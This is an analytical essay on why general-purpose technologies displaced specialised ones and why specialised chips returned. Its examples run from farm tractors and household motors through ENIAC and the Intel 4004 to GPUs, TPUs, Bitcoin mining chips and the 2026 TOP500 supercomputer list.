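The best evidence that versatility caused the change comes from comparing wheat and corn counties. Gross studied about 1,000 counties in the Midwest. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose about 4 percentage points more in counties with 10 points more of their farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. During the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. In the 1940 census, which recorded the age of tractors, wheat farmers were much more likely to have one from before 1930, and corn farmers one from after 1935.

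Sally Clarke argued in 1991 that Corn Belt farmers adopted tractors late because they lacked credit until the New Deal programmes of the 1930s. But the delay remains when Gross controls for farm size, mortgage debt, federal relief and several other factors. White had already pointed out that about 80% of Midwestern farms owned a car by 1930, when only 25% had a tractor. Mechanical corn harvesters, which needed a tractor to run, can't explain much of the timing either, since at most 10% of Iowa farms had one in 1940, whereas 55% had a tractor. Credit may have affected how fast individual farmers bought tractors, but the tractor's design explains much better why wheat and corn farmers bought at different times.

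Even the general-purpose tractor took decades to displace the horse. Olmstead and Rhode give these percentages of American farms:

| Power on the farm | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules only | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractors only | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Some of these farms had older tractors that could not do every job, but Olmstead and Rhode also stress that a farmer who already owned healthy horses had little reason to get rid of them at once. The spread of tractors also affected the prices of horses and feed, presumably by reducing demand for both, which would have made an existing team cheaper to keep. Counting the farms that kept horses therefore understates how quickly tractors took over the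 work. By another of Olmstead and Rhode's measures, tractors already supplied about 65% of the pulling power on American farms in 1940, up from 11% in 1920.

The general-purpose tractor lost some of its harvest work to specialised machines. Farmers at first used tractors to pull combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass. According to White, manufacturers later built the engine and driver's cab into the combine itself, and did the same with machines for picking corn and cotton.

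### The shared motor at home

Households in the 1910s could similarly choose between one shared motor and a motor in every appliance. Hamilton Beach sold its home motor for $11.50. *Embrace the Swarm* recounts that the 1918 Sears, Roebuck catalogue offered a five-pound version with attachments including an egg beater, a fan, a mixer and a grinder. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35 in 1917, which Thompson and Spanuth put at 28% of an average household's monthly income. On the same basis, the home motor cost about 9%.

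The $35 price included the sewing machine, so the two prices are not directly comparable. The home motor was a bargain mainly for people who already owned a hand-powered machine. A household with several such machines could electrify them all for much less than it would cost to replace them.

The shared motor lost anyway, though slowly. Oliver's *The Fractional Horsepower Motor and Its Impact on Canadian Society and Culture* describes how sellers in Canada around 1915 promoted an electric motor that hung from the ceiling and drove household machines through belts. By the middle of the century, manufacturers generally sealed the motor inside the appliance.

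Thompson and Spanuth think the home motor failed because motors did not improve fast enough. If their performance per dollar had risen as quickly as that of computer chips, a motor powerful enough for a blender could have cost no more than the one in a small fan, and manufacturers could have put that one design into nearly everything. Instead, powerful motors stayed expensive, so each appliance got a motor of its own size. The home motor's attachments used between 41 and 70 watts in 1919. By comparison, Thompson and Spanuth cite a 2017 blender that used 1,400 watts and a hand-held fan that used 4.

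The designer Donald Norman gave nearly the opposite explanation in *The Invisible Computer* (1998), a book mainly about the future of the personal computer. According to a summary by Interesting Thing of the Day, motors were at first large, heavy and expensive, so people bought one and added accessories. When motors became small and cheap, manufacturers could hide one inside each device. In the chapter *What's Wrong with the PC?*, Norman adds that a device for many tasks has to compromise on its shape and controls, so it does none of them especially well.

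So Thompson and Spanuth blame slow improvement, while Norman says improvement made the shared motor unnecessary. Arithmetic supports Norman's reasoning. Suppose a household has five appliances and a motor costs $10. Sharing one motor among them saves $40. If the price falls to $2, sharing saves only $8, but moving the motor from the mixer to the sewing machine is as much trouble as before.

Thompson and Spanuth's chip model gives the opposite result because only its universal chips improve, whereas progress in electric motors made both the shared motor and the built-in ones cheaper.

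The two explanations could both be right because they answer somewhat different questions. Norman explains why households stopped moving one motor between appliances, while Thompson and Spanuth explain why manufacturers did not put the same motor into every appliance. Motors might have become cheap enough to put one in every fan while a blender motor was still too expensive to use in a fan.

Norman's explanation for why households stopped sharing one motor among several appliances seems stronger. The home motor was powerful enough to run a fan or a sewing machine, yet built-in motors replaced it there too. The power ratings that Thompson and Spanuth cite for modern appliances are also weak evidence of the cause, because most manufacturers had switched to built-in motors decades before 2017.

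Many factories used one large motor to drive a group of machines through shafts and belts. Lack of power was not the problem, but here too, sharing a motor had drawbacks that a better shared motor would not have removed. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories increasingly gave each machine its own motor during the 1920s. This saved energy and let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. The old system lasted as long as it did partly because existing plants were still serviceable.

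Sharing a motor made more sense for occasional work. *Electric motors for the farm*, a guide, recommends using one quarter-horsepower motor (about 186 watts) for dozens of chores, such as pumping water and shelling corn. A good one cost $11.50, the same as the home motor. Because the guide is undated, the comparison does not show how fast motors improved.

A better test would use the prices of small motors from about 1910 to 1940, grouped by power, and the sales of home motors and their attachments. If Norman is right, sales of attachments, even those for light jobs like sewing, should have fallen as small motors became cheaper. If a lack of power was the main problem, the home motor should have lost the heavy jobs first and kept the light ones for much longer. Manufacturers' parts lists could test the other half of Thompson and Spanuth's explanation, which predicts that appliance makers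 would use the same motor in more products wherever the price of extra power fell fastest.

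## Why did programmable computers replace dedicated calculating machines?

In the 1930s the US Army's best machine for calculating the paths of shells was a differential analyser, which solved equations by turning shafts. Its main part was the integrator, a small wheel that rolled on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel sat from the disc's centre, the faster it turned, so the machine could add up a quantity that kept changing. The analyser could handle many equations, but its operators had to rearrange the shafts and gears for each new one, which could take days.

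The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, an electronic computer, for the Army during the Second World War. ENIAC could calculate the path of a shell's 60-second flight in 30 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for a differential analyser and about 20 hours for a skilled person with a desk calculator (Weik, 1961). But its operators had to set it up by hand, with cables and switches, and preparing and checking each new problem took weeks.

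If setting up ENIAC took two weeks, it had to compute about 1,400 trajectories to make up the lost time, because it saved 14.5 minutes on each one compared with an analyser that was ready to run. The Army could accept that because its firing tables required thousands of trajectories, but a scientist with one unusual problem often couldn't.

### From rewiring to loading a program

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realised that ENIAC's parts could form a different kind of computer. *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope) describes how Adele Goldstine and other colleagues designed one permanent arrangement of the cables. With this wiring, ENIAC read two-digit codes from banks of switches. Each code stood for an operation, such as storing a number or jumping to another place in the program. Operators could change the problem by setting the switches to new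 codes, without moving the cables. The system first ran successfully in April 1948, and by August 1952 operators had used it on about 75 problems.

The change made ENIAC slower. An addition took 1,200 microseconds instead of 200, and the machine could no longer do several operations at once. For most jobs, the time saved in set-up outweighed the slowdown. If set-up fell from two weeks to two days and all calculation became six times slower, any job that had needed less than about 58 hours of calculation would finish sooner. The slowdown was probably less than sixfold for large simulations, which spent much of their time reading and punching cards.

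ENIAC's instructions were still set on switches. Its successors kept them in the same electronic memory as their data, so loading a new program was no harder than loading new numbers. This is what people usually mean by a stored-program computer, although Haigh, Priestley and Rope show in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that the phrase has covered several different ideas. J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, saw another advantage in a shared memory. Some problems need long programs and little data, and others the reverse. A shared memory lets each user divide the space to suit the problem, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right proportion in advance.

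The new computers were also simpler. EDSAC, which began work at Cambridge University in 1949, had about 3,000 vacuum tubes, compared with nearly 18,000 in ENIAC. Most of the reduction came from a better kind of memory, and some from using a single adder to do one operation at a time. EDSAC took 1,500 microseconds for an addition, far longer than ENIAC in its original form, but it was cheaper to build for its capacity and much quicker to switch between problems. Making a computer more flexible did not require more hardware, whereas making a machine tool more flexible did.

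Hand wiring still made sense for short programs. The plugboard on IBM's 604 calculator held up to 60 instructions. In 1949 Nathaniel Rochester of IBM argued that beyond a certain complexity the board and the work of wiring it cost too much, and proposed reading the program from punched cards into memory instead.

### What universality promises

Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that a single machine could do the work of all others of its kind. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing described a universal machine U that takes a description of any machine M, together with M's input x, and produces the result that M would:

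U(M, x) = M(x).

The result covers only computable tasks, and Turing showed in the same paper that some well-defined tasks are not computable. It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and it does not show whether the universal machine will be fast or cheap enough to compete. Hennie and Stearns put a limit on the slowdown in 1966, when they proved that a universal machine with two tapes can reproduce t steps of a machine with more tapes in a number of steps proportional to t log t. But the constant of proportionality can be ten or a hundred, and a difference that large would decide most purchases.

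Part of the penalty comes from how designers divide the space on a chip between calculating units and memory that keeps data close by. Thompson and Spanuth explain that the best mix depends on the task, so the designer of a universal chip has to compromise.

ENIAC became easier to use in 1948 because switching it between problems took less work. Universality can't explain the improvement, because in theory ENIAC was universal from the start. Thompson and Spanuth credit both Turing and von Neumann with the breakthroughs behind general-purpose computing, but Haigh and colleagues think it is a mistake to trace the main idea of von Neumann's design to Turing.

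### Intel's calculator chip

By the late 1960s, electronic equipment manufacturers had a similar problem with chips. Each new function required a new circuit, and the design cost was hard to recover. *The History of the Microcomputer* (Mazor, 1995) estimates that a custom chip needed a market of about 100,000 systems, and that calculators were the only commercial product with such sales. In an interview quoted in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997), Intel's president, Robert Noyce, recalled a discussion at an earlier employer about how many new circuits the industry would need. The answer was ten designs a day, at a time when each took a year.

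In 1969 Busicom ordered a set of specialised chips from Intel, with separate ones for jobs such as running the printer, but Intel had only a handful of circuit designers. Ted Hoff, who was studying the order, noticed that Busicom's logic was much more complicated than that of a small general-purpose computer he used. He proposed a processor with a few simple instructions, and longer programs to make up for its simplicity. The programs would be stored in memory chips, which Intel already made and which were easier to design because they repeat the same small circuit.

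The resulting processor, the 4004, had about 2,300 transistors and belonged to a set of four chips. It was slow, but calculators didn't need much speed. Mazor, who worked on the design, says each digit of an addition took 80 microseconds, so adding two 16-digit numbers took about 1.3 milliseconds. Nobody pressing keys would notice a delay that short, so a faster dedicated circuit wouldn't have helped the customer.

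Busicom had exclusive rights to the chips, but in 1971 it was struggling and wanted lower prices. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics* says Intel returned Busicom's $60,000 investment in exchange for the right to sell the 4004 for everything except calculators. Aspray reports that Busicom sold about 100,000 machines containing the chips.

These figures give a rough idea of how sharing a design helps small markets. A firm making 5,000 taxi meters would pay $12 a meter for its own $60,000 chip design, but only 57 cents if the cost were also spread over Busicom's 100,000 machines. The real development cost was probably higher. Aspray reports that 40 million yen, about $110,000 at the time, funded the contract.

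Intel was slow to see the wider market for its processors. One of its marketers reasoned that minicomputer sales totalled 20,000, that a latecomer might win a tenth of them, and that 2,000 processors were not worth the trouble. This estimate counted only products that were already computers. According to a biography quoted in EEJournal's *Say Happy 50th Birthday to the Microprocessor, Part 2*, Noyce had been asking customers who wanted simple custom circuits why they didn't program a computer instead. They replied that they could, but that it would be too expensive. *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (Bresnahan, 2010) argues that such misjudgements are common because inventors rarely know much about the needs of other industries.

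A general-purpose chip also had fixed costs. Engineers who were used to wiring circuits had to learn to write programs, and for a while Intel spent more on printing and mailing manuals than it earned from microprocessors. It recovered some of that money by selling tools for developing programs. By 1974 microprocessors made up about 30% of the company's sales.

Noyce and Hoff later called the microprocessor a necessary invention. Aspray disagrees, pointing out that they listed other possible solutions themselves, including using computers to design custom chips. Cheaper design would have made dedicated chips economical at lower volumes, so the high cost of design in 1970 was an important reason the 4004 succeeded.

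### Winning inside dedicated products

The 4004 did not clearly beat dedicated chips in the calculator market. Busicom gave the order for its small desk calculator to another firm, Mostek, which replaced 22 chips with a single dedicated one in late 1970. In September 1971, two months before Intel advertised the 4004, Texas Instruments announced a one-chip calculator for under $20 in volume. The 4004 sold for less than $100 in quantity and needed separate memory chips. Hoff himself doubted that the processor's generality had been worth much to Busicom.

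But the Texas Instruments chip also ran a program. EEJournal's *A History of Early Microcontrollers, Part 1* explains that the chip's designer, Gary Boone, was tired of developing slightly different chips for every calculator company. His chip held 320 instructions in permanent memory. The factory could change these instructions without redesigning the rest of the chip, but the calculator's buyer couldn't change them. This flexibility helped Texas Instruments, which eventually sold more than 15 versions.

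Manufacturers began building processors into other products in much the same way. Mazor lists taxi meters, petrol pumps, traffic lights, lifts and vending machines among the typical uses of the 4004 and its companion chips. In each case the manufacturer replaced wired logic with a program, which it could correct or extend without designing a new circuit. It could also buy the same processor as firms in unrelated industries.

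The 4004's designers expected control devices of this kind to be its main market, and by number of units they were right. Faggin and colleagues report that in the mid-1990s the industry made a few billion microcontrollers, which are small processors that usually have memory and connections on the same chip, each year. Manufacturers sold only tens of millions of personal computers a year. More than half of the microcontrollers made in 1995 were still about as capable as the original 4004 set, and a typical microcontroller cost between 30 cents and $10.

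### Word processors and personal computers

In the late 1970s many offices bought dedicated word processors, computers that did little except edit and print text. The system that Wang Laboratories introduced in 1976 cost about $30,000. IBM's Displaywriter, launched in 1980, started at $7,895 with a printer. A year later, IBM's new personal computer cost about $4,500 with two disk drives and a printer, plus about $500 for a word-processing program.

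The price gap was smaller than it looks, because the cheaper printer was not good enough for formal letters. The personal computer did not have a more advanced processor either. Mazor notes that IBM chose Intel's processors for both a word processor and the personal computer. The Displaywriter was already a general-purpose computer inside, but IBM sold it only for word processing.

The personal computer's main advantage was that it served several needs. An office could use one machine for letters and budgets, and after 1983 the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 gave many firms a reason to buy a computer before they thought about word processing. The advantage grew because independent firms could sell programs to every owner of a compatible machine. One such program, MultiMate, closely imitated Wang's word processor. Competition among makers of compatible computers later lowered hardware prices.

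Wang's collapse is weaker evidence for the advantage of general-purpose machines than it may seem. The company had annual sales of about $3 billion in the late 1980s and filed for bankruptcy in 1992. By then much of its business was in general-purpose minicomputers, which personal computers also undercut. Wang had also announced products it couldn't deliver on time, kept its systems incompatible with other makers' for too long, and made the founder's son president shortly before the heavy losses began. Better managers might have saved the company, probably by selling software or personal computers, but they could hardly have kept the dedicated word processor as a standard office machine.

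### Lisp machines and workstations

Lisp machines were computers built to run Lisp, a language many AI researchers used. Whether a value in a Lisp program is a number or a list often can't be determined until the program runs, so the program has to keep checking. Machines from Symbolics, the best-known maker, attached extra bits to each value to mark its type, and their circuits checked these bits while doing the arithmetic. An ordinary processor needed additional instructions to check types.

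This advantage was real but temporary. If it made a Lisp machine three times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and workstations then improved by 50% a year while Lisp machines improved by 20%, the lead would disappear in about five years. These rates are invented, but workstation makers did have much more money for development. Sales at Sun Microsystems passed $1 billion in 1988, roughly ten times Symbolics' best year. In 1989 Sun sold a fast workstation without a hard disk for about $9,000, whereas Lisp machines had commonly cost $50,000 to $100,000 or more earlier in the decade.

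General-purpose workstations seem to have replaced Lisp machines mainly because they improved faster, which also made their hardware cheaper. A common standard for Lisp, published in 1984, helped too by making it easier to move programs to ordinary workstations. In the early 1990s Symbolics released a program that let a general-purpose workstation imitate Symbolics' own Lisp machines. This was a commercial version of U(M, x) = M(x), in which a universal machine U, given a description of machine M, produces the same output as M for input x.

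Demand for commercial AI also fell sharply in the late 1980s, which would have hurt Symbolics even without competition from Sun. The company had signed long leases on buildings it didn't need, and its leaders fought over whether to concentrate on hardware or software. These problems may explain why Symbolics failed so quickly. But other makers of Lisp machines left the market too, which suggests that poor management was not the main reason the machines disappeared.

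### Vector supercomputers and clusters

A vector supercomputer applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits problems such as weather forecasting. It is programmable, but its designers give up a lot to make this kind of arithmetic fast. The Cray-1 of 1976 could do up to 160 million calculations a second and cost about $8 million.

By the mid-1990s researchers could connect ordinary microprocessors into a cluster and divide a problem among them. In 1996 two American groups each built a cluster of 16 Pentium Pro processors for about $50,000 and ran simulations on it at more than a billion calculations a second. Cray's largest T90, from 1995, had 32 vector processors and cost about $35 million. Its peak speed was about 58 billion calculations a second, so each billion calculations a second cost about $600,000.

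The cluster cost about a twelfth as much for its speed, even though its speed was measured on actual work and Cray's was a theoretical maximum. But the work was simulating how large numbers of bodies attract each other, which divides unusually well among processors. On problems whose parts constantly exchange data, a cheap cluster would have been idle much of the time while data crossed its network.

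Cheaper hardware explains this case best. The buyers of millions of personal computers had already paid for the microprocessor's design, while Cray had to recover its costs from a few hundred customers at most. Rapid improvement in microprocessors widened the gap, as Thompson and Spanuth's model predicts. Shared software favoured Cray's machines at first, because users had to rewrite their programs to divide the work across a cluster. The end of the Cold War also reduced the military demand that had supported expensive supercomputers.

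Vector machines made up about two-thirds of the world's 500 fastest computers in 1993 and less than a tenth ten years later. They remained competitive for some work. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, with 5,120 vector processors, became the fastest computer in the world by a factor of almost five, and it held first place for more than two years. Microprocessor designers also added vector instructions to their own chips, so the winning machines absorbed part of the specialised design. (Later supercomputers added GPUs and other accelerators.)

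### Where dedicated circuits survived

Some jobs are too fast for a general-purpose processor. A network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can deliver almost 15 million of the smallest data packets a second. A processor running at 3 billion cycles a second has about 200 cycles to handle each packet. With 48 such connections, it has about four cycles per packet, too few even to look up where the packet should go. Makers of large network switches therefore use dedicated chips to forward packets and leave slower tasks, such as changing the switch's settings, to an ordinary processor.

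Dedicated circuits survived in quartz watches because they used less power than a processor would. A crystal in the watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a chain of 15 simple circuits, each halving the rate, reduces this to one pulse a second. The chain uses so little power that a tiny battery can last for years. A processor could count the vibrations, but it would do more switching for the same result, and a plain watch doesn't need to run other programs.

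Railways long controlled their signals with special relays because they were reliable. If the power failed, gravity pulled the relay open and the signal turned red. Engineers could examine every way such a device might fail, which is much harder with a processor and its software. In 1985, British Rail introduced a system that used general-purpose chips instead. It ran the same signalling program on three microprocessors and required at least two to agree. Even with two extra processors, it could replace large rooms of relays.

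## Why did specialised chips come back?

Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors, according to Thompson and Spanuth. By November 2026, 291 of the 500 did (ServerNews, *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, 2026). Most of these processors are GPUs (graphics processing units), originally designed to draw images on screens. The machines still need CPUs to run their operating systems, but GPUs do most of the arithmetic.

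### How specialisation buys speed

A specialised chip has a large advantage only on certain calculations. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that help: the work divides into many parallel parts, is regular, needs little access to memory, and tolerates low precision.

GPUs rely mainly on doing many calculations in parallel. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server processor that does 28 calculations at once with an Nvidia GPU that does 3,584. The GPU runs at 1.1 billion cycles a second, about a third of the Intel chip's speed, so on these figures it does 40 to 54 times as many calculations a second. This overstates the gap, because the figure of 28 counts the instruction streams the Intel chip can run and leaves out its vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers. Counting the vector units, the chip's 14 cores can do 224 multiplications at once on ordinary 32-bit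 numbers, which reduces the GPU's theoretical lead to between five and seven times.

Nvidia reported speed-ups from 5 times for a plasma simulation to more than 35 times for an image-recognition network. The highest figures are probably also due in part to the GPU's faster memory and better-tuned software. Programs gain much less if part of the work has to run in sequence. If a GPU does 90% of a program's work 50 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole program runs only 8.5 times faster.

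A chip needs less hardware if its work is predictable. A CPU has circuits that predict which instruction will come next and keep recently used data nearby in case the program needs it again. If a chip always does the same steps in the same order, its designer can leave out much of this hardware and schedule when data arrives. The Nvidia GPU takes 80 cycles to fetch data from its closest memory, compared with 5 to 12 for the Intel chip, but it can move almost ten times as much data a second. That is a good tradeoff if the data a program will need is known in advance.

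Extra arithmetic units don't help if they are waiting for data, so they are most useful for calculations that use each number many times. Neural networks mainly multiply tables of numbers, and multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables uses each number in a thousand multiplications. A database instead looks up scattered records and does little with each. One expert told Thompson and Spanuth that a special database processor had clearly been desirable for decades, but that database calculations were poorly suited to one.

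Lower precision saves space on the chip. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. A designer can therefore fit roughly sixteen small multipliers in the space of one large one. Neural networks usually tolerate the lower precision because they add up many products, and small rounding errors largely cancel out.

### Slower progress, heat and demand

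For decades, transistors used less power as they shrank, so each new processor could have more of them and run faster without overheating. This stopped in about 2005. In the official figures, CPUs' yearly gain in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 2000–04 to 29% in 2004–08 and 8% in 2008–13. The last figure is probably much too low, given the price estimates by Byrne and colleagues described earlier.

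The heat explanation does not depend on those price statistics. Once heat limits a chip's speed, the way to do more calculations is to use less energy on each one. A specialised chip that needs a tenth of the energy per calculation can do ten times as many with the same cooling. The heat limit probably explains the timing of specialised chips' return better than the thresholds in Thompson and Spanuth's model do.

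Demand mattered too, because a specialised chip was worth paying for only if buyers needed a lot of one kind of calculation. Video games created that demand for GPUs long before improvements in CPU speed slowed.

### GPUs and Google's TPU

Nearly every personal computer could display graphics, but at first few programmers used GPUs for anything else. To do so, they had to recast a scientific problem as a drawing task and store its numbers as if they were pixel colours. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write code for its GPUs in a version of the common language C. Researchers could then buy a gaming card and write ordinary-looking code for it.

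The most important result came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest for labelling photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Its designers had trained it on two gaming GPUs, which let them use a much larger network than they could have trained on CPUs in the same time. Neural networks then became the standard method in the field, and their users became major customers for GPUs.

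Google went further by developing the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that could only run neural networks. In 2013 it had estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would require twice as much data-centre capacity. The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, which passed data directly to their neighbours and so accessed memory less often. Experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Thompson and Spanuth report Google's claim that the performance gain equalled seven years of Moore's law, or about elevenfold if performance doubles every two years.

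The TPU could have been worth building even if CPUs had still been improving by 48% a year. At that rate, CPUs would have needed about six years to catch up with its elevenfold lead. The chip could have repaid its development cost well before then, because the alternative, a second set of data centres, would have cost Google billions. For a buyer of this size, the amount of computing it needed mattered more than the slowdown in CPU improvement.

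### Mining chips

Bitcoin is an even clearer case. Miners earn new bitcoins by guessing numbers and running each one through a fixed scrambling function until a result falls below a target. Every guess is independent and uses the same steps on only 80 bytes of data. The work has three of the four helpful properties to an extreme degree. It lacks the fourth, tolerance for reduced precision, because a single wrong bit ruins the answer.

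Bitcoin miners started with CPUs in 2009, soon moved to GPUs and had dedicated chips by early 2013. One of the first dedicated machines made roughly 110 million guesses per joule of energy, about fifty times as many as a good GPU and perhaps a thousand times as many as a CPU. Even if CPUs had improved by 48% a year, they would have needed nearly 18 years to close a thousandfold gap, so slower progress in CPUs can't have been the main reason miners switched.

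The way Bitcoin pays its miners also pushed them to specialise. The system adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however fast the machines are. A miner with a faster chip can therefore earn more only by taking income from other miners, and those who kept their GPUs soon spent more on electricity than they earned.

But a mining chip is worthless if the function changes. In 2018 the developers of another cryptocurrency, Monero, changed its function to shut out dedicated chips, and a year later they adopted one designed to suit CPUs.

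### Why Cell and ClearSpeed failed

IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which reached the market in Sony's PlayStation 3 in 2006. It combined one ordinary core with eight simpler ones for fast arithmetic. Each simpler core could work directly only on its own 256 kilobytes of memory, so programmers had to divide the work among the cores and write instructions to move all data in and out of that memory. Thompson and Spanuth report that the makers discontinued the line after three years, partly because it was hard to program.

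IBM stopped developing successors to Cell, but Sony eventually sold more than 80 million PlayStation 3 consoles, so the chip's fixed cost was spread over plenty of units. Cell's problem was the cost of writing software for it, which each developer had to pay separately. Sony's next console, in 2013, used a more conventional processor and a GPU.

ClearSpeed, a British company, sold boards that added parallel arithmetic to scientific computers. It had no games market to fund its designs, and it cut back its business in 2008 because of low sales. The Tokyo Institute of Technology installed ClearSpeed boards in its TSUBAME supercomputer in 2006 and added hundreds of Nvidia GPUs to the same machine two years later. Sales to millions of other customers had already paid for the GPUs' design, as with the microprocessors that undercut Cray.

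### Fragmentation or a new shared platform?

GPUs became important outside graphics because Nvidia made them more general, and chemists, banks and AI researchers all ended up on the same platform. This history doesn't fit well with Thompson and Spanuth's description of the return of specialised chips as "fragmentation", in which users move to separate kinds of hardware that improve at different rates. *The General Purpose Pendulum* (Loukides, 2022) makes the related point that GPUs are much less specialised than the dedicated vector processors that came before them.

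GPUs have benefited from the same feedback loop between sales and improvement that once favoured CPUs. A GPU is specialised compared with a CPU, since most software cannot run on it, but general compared with a mining chip. Thompson and Spanuth accept that GPUs benefited a broad range of applications. They forecast that later specialisation will be narrower, because slower progress in CPUs makes it worthwhile to design chips for smaller markets. Growing GPU sales are therefore weak evidence for fragmentation, and the success of chips that do much less than a GPU would be better evidence.

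### Do chips swing back and forth?

Some engineers see these changes as part of a cycle. In 1968 Theodore Myer and Ivan Sutherland described designing a processor to draw pictures on a computer's display. They kept adding useful features until it was a general-purpose computer. It then seemed sensible to give that computer a simple drawing processor of its own, and the process could start again. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation".

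GPUs went through a similar cycle. Early graphics chips performed a fixed series of steps. Manufacturers made those steps programmable around 2001, CUDA let programmers use the chips for other work, and in 2017 Nvidia added special circuits for neural networks. Google's TPU also became more general. The first version could only run trained networks, but the second could also train them. Cryptocurrency mining chips never became general, because their owners had no other use for them. The cycle seems to continue only when users keep finding new uses for a chip. Myer and Sutherland also gave no timetable, so their idea is more useful for explaining the pattern than for forecasting it.

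Tsugio Makimoto, a Japanese semiconductor executive, proposed that the industry alternates between standard and customised chips about every ten years, a pattern known as "Makimoto's wave". His timetable had customised chips leading from 2007 to 2017 and standard ones from 2017 to 2027. Since 2017, Google and Amazon have greatly expanded their custom chips, which counts against the prediction. But Nvidia's GPUs, a standard product that anyone can buy, have dominated the market for AI chips, which supports it. The theory isn't much use for forecasting if either result can count as support. Testing it would require choosing a measure in advance, such as the share of spending that goes to chips designed for a single buyer.

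Loukides also writes of a pendulum, but describes a single swing towards generality that lasted some 70 years, which would make a full cycle well over a century long. Another observer of the same industry sees a cycle of about twenty years, so the pattern probably depends on which products each one looks at.

### The 2018 forecast in 2026

Thompson and Spanuth found that the share of new supercomputers with specialised processors was rising by about 3 percentage points a year. That trend has continued. A little over a quarter of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list had specialised processors in late 2018, compared with 58% in November 2026. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that machines with GPUs or similar chips supplied an even larger share of the list's total performance, 86% in November 2025.

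But the fastest machine on the list has no GPUs. China's LineShine, which uses 304-core CPUs, took first place in June 2026 and still held it in November. The table compares it with El Capitan, the fastest GPU machine, using figures from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that.

| Test | LineShine (CPUs only) | El Capitan (CPUs and GPUs) |
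|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.20 exaflops | 1.81 exaflops |
| Work limited by memory | 22.0 petaflops | 17.4 petaflops |
| Mixed precision | 7.9 exaflops | 16.7 exaflops |
| 64-bit calculations per joule | 52 billion | 61 billion |

The GPU machine's big advantage is in mixed precision, where the computer does most of the calculation with shorter numbers and then corrects the result. At full precision, the GPU machine is only 17% more energy-efficient than LineShine, and Aurora, another American machine with GPUs, is half as efficient as LineShine. On the memory test, both leading machines run at only about 1% of the speed they reach in ordinary arithmetic, so extra arithmetic units hardly help.

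LineShine's builders had a limited choice of designs. The Chinese journalist 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that American export controls prevented them from using American GPUs. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, adds that China has the money and electricity to build a bigger machine instead of a denser one. LineShine's processors also include some specialised hardware, in the form of powerful vector units. Still, LineShine shows that the penalty for avoiding GPUs can be small in traditional scientific computing.

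The TOP500 is also becoming a less useful sample, as more new hardware goes to AI data centres. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Nvidia supplied over 60% of this capacity, and Google and Amazon supplied most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026).

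When Thompson and Spanuth wrote their paper, large technology companies such as Google were among the first to invest in specialised chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Microsoft and Meta make far fewer custom chips than Google. Five companies owned 71% of the total capacity, so few others could buy on this scale.

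Smaller users can still rent specialised chips from cloud companies, a possibility Thompson and Spanuth foresaw. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. AMD says in *AAI 2026* (2026) that Anthropic will also deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and use Claude to help improve AMD's software. If AI makes it cheap to adapt programs to different chips, CUDA will do less to keep customers with Nvidia. Users could then spread across more kinds of chip without being locked into any.

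The gloomier part of the forecast has been less accurate so far. Thompson and Spanuth expected CPUs to lose the customers who paid for their progress. They calculated that, if costs and sales continued on their trends, the market could support only one maker of the most advanced chips by some time between 2026 and 2032. They concluded that the trends could not last, and that within about ten years manufacturers would have to release new generations of chips much more slowly. They assumed that sales would grow by about 5% a year, which would have raised the industry's annual sales from $343 billion in 2016 to about $530 billion in 2025. Actual sales were well over $700 billion, partly because of AI. They also cited a prediction that factories would make "5-nanometre" chips at scale by 2026, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was doing so in 2020. The same factories can make both CPUs and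 AI chips, so customers who switch from CPUs to GPUs still help to pay for part of the CPU's progress.

### Chips for one kind of model, or one model

The strongest test of the forecast is whether chips much more specialised than GPUs succeed. In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The company said Sohu was ten times as fast as Nvidia's next GPU but could not run most older kinds of network, including those that choose advertisements on Instagram. By mid-2026 Etched reported more than $1 billion in contracts, though customers were still testing its systems, according to Converge Digest. By then the systems could also run Mamba, which is not a transformer. Like Myer and Sutherland, Etched may have found that customers wanted a less specialised chip than the one originally planned.

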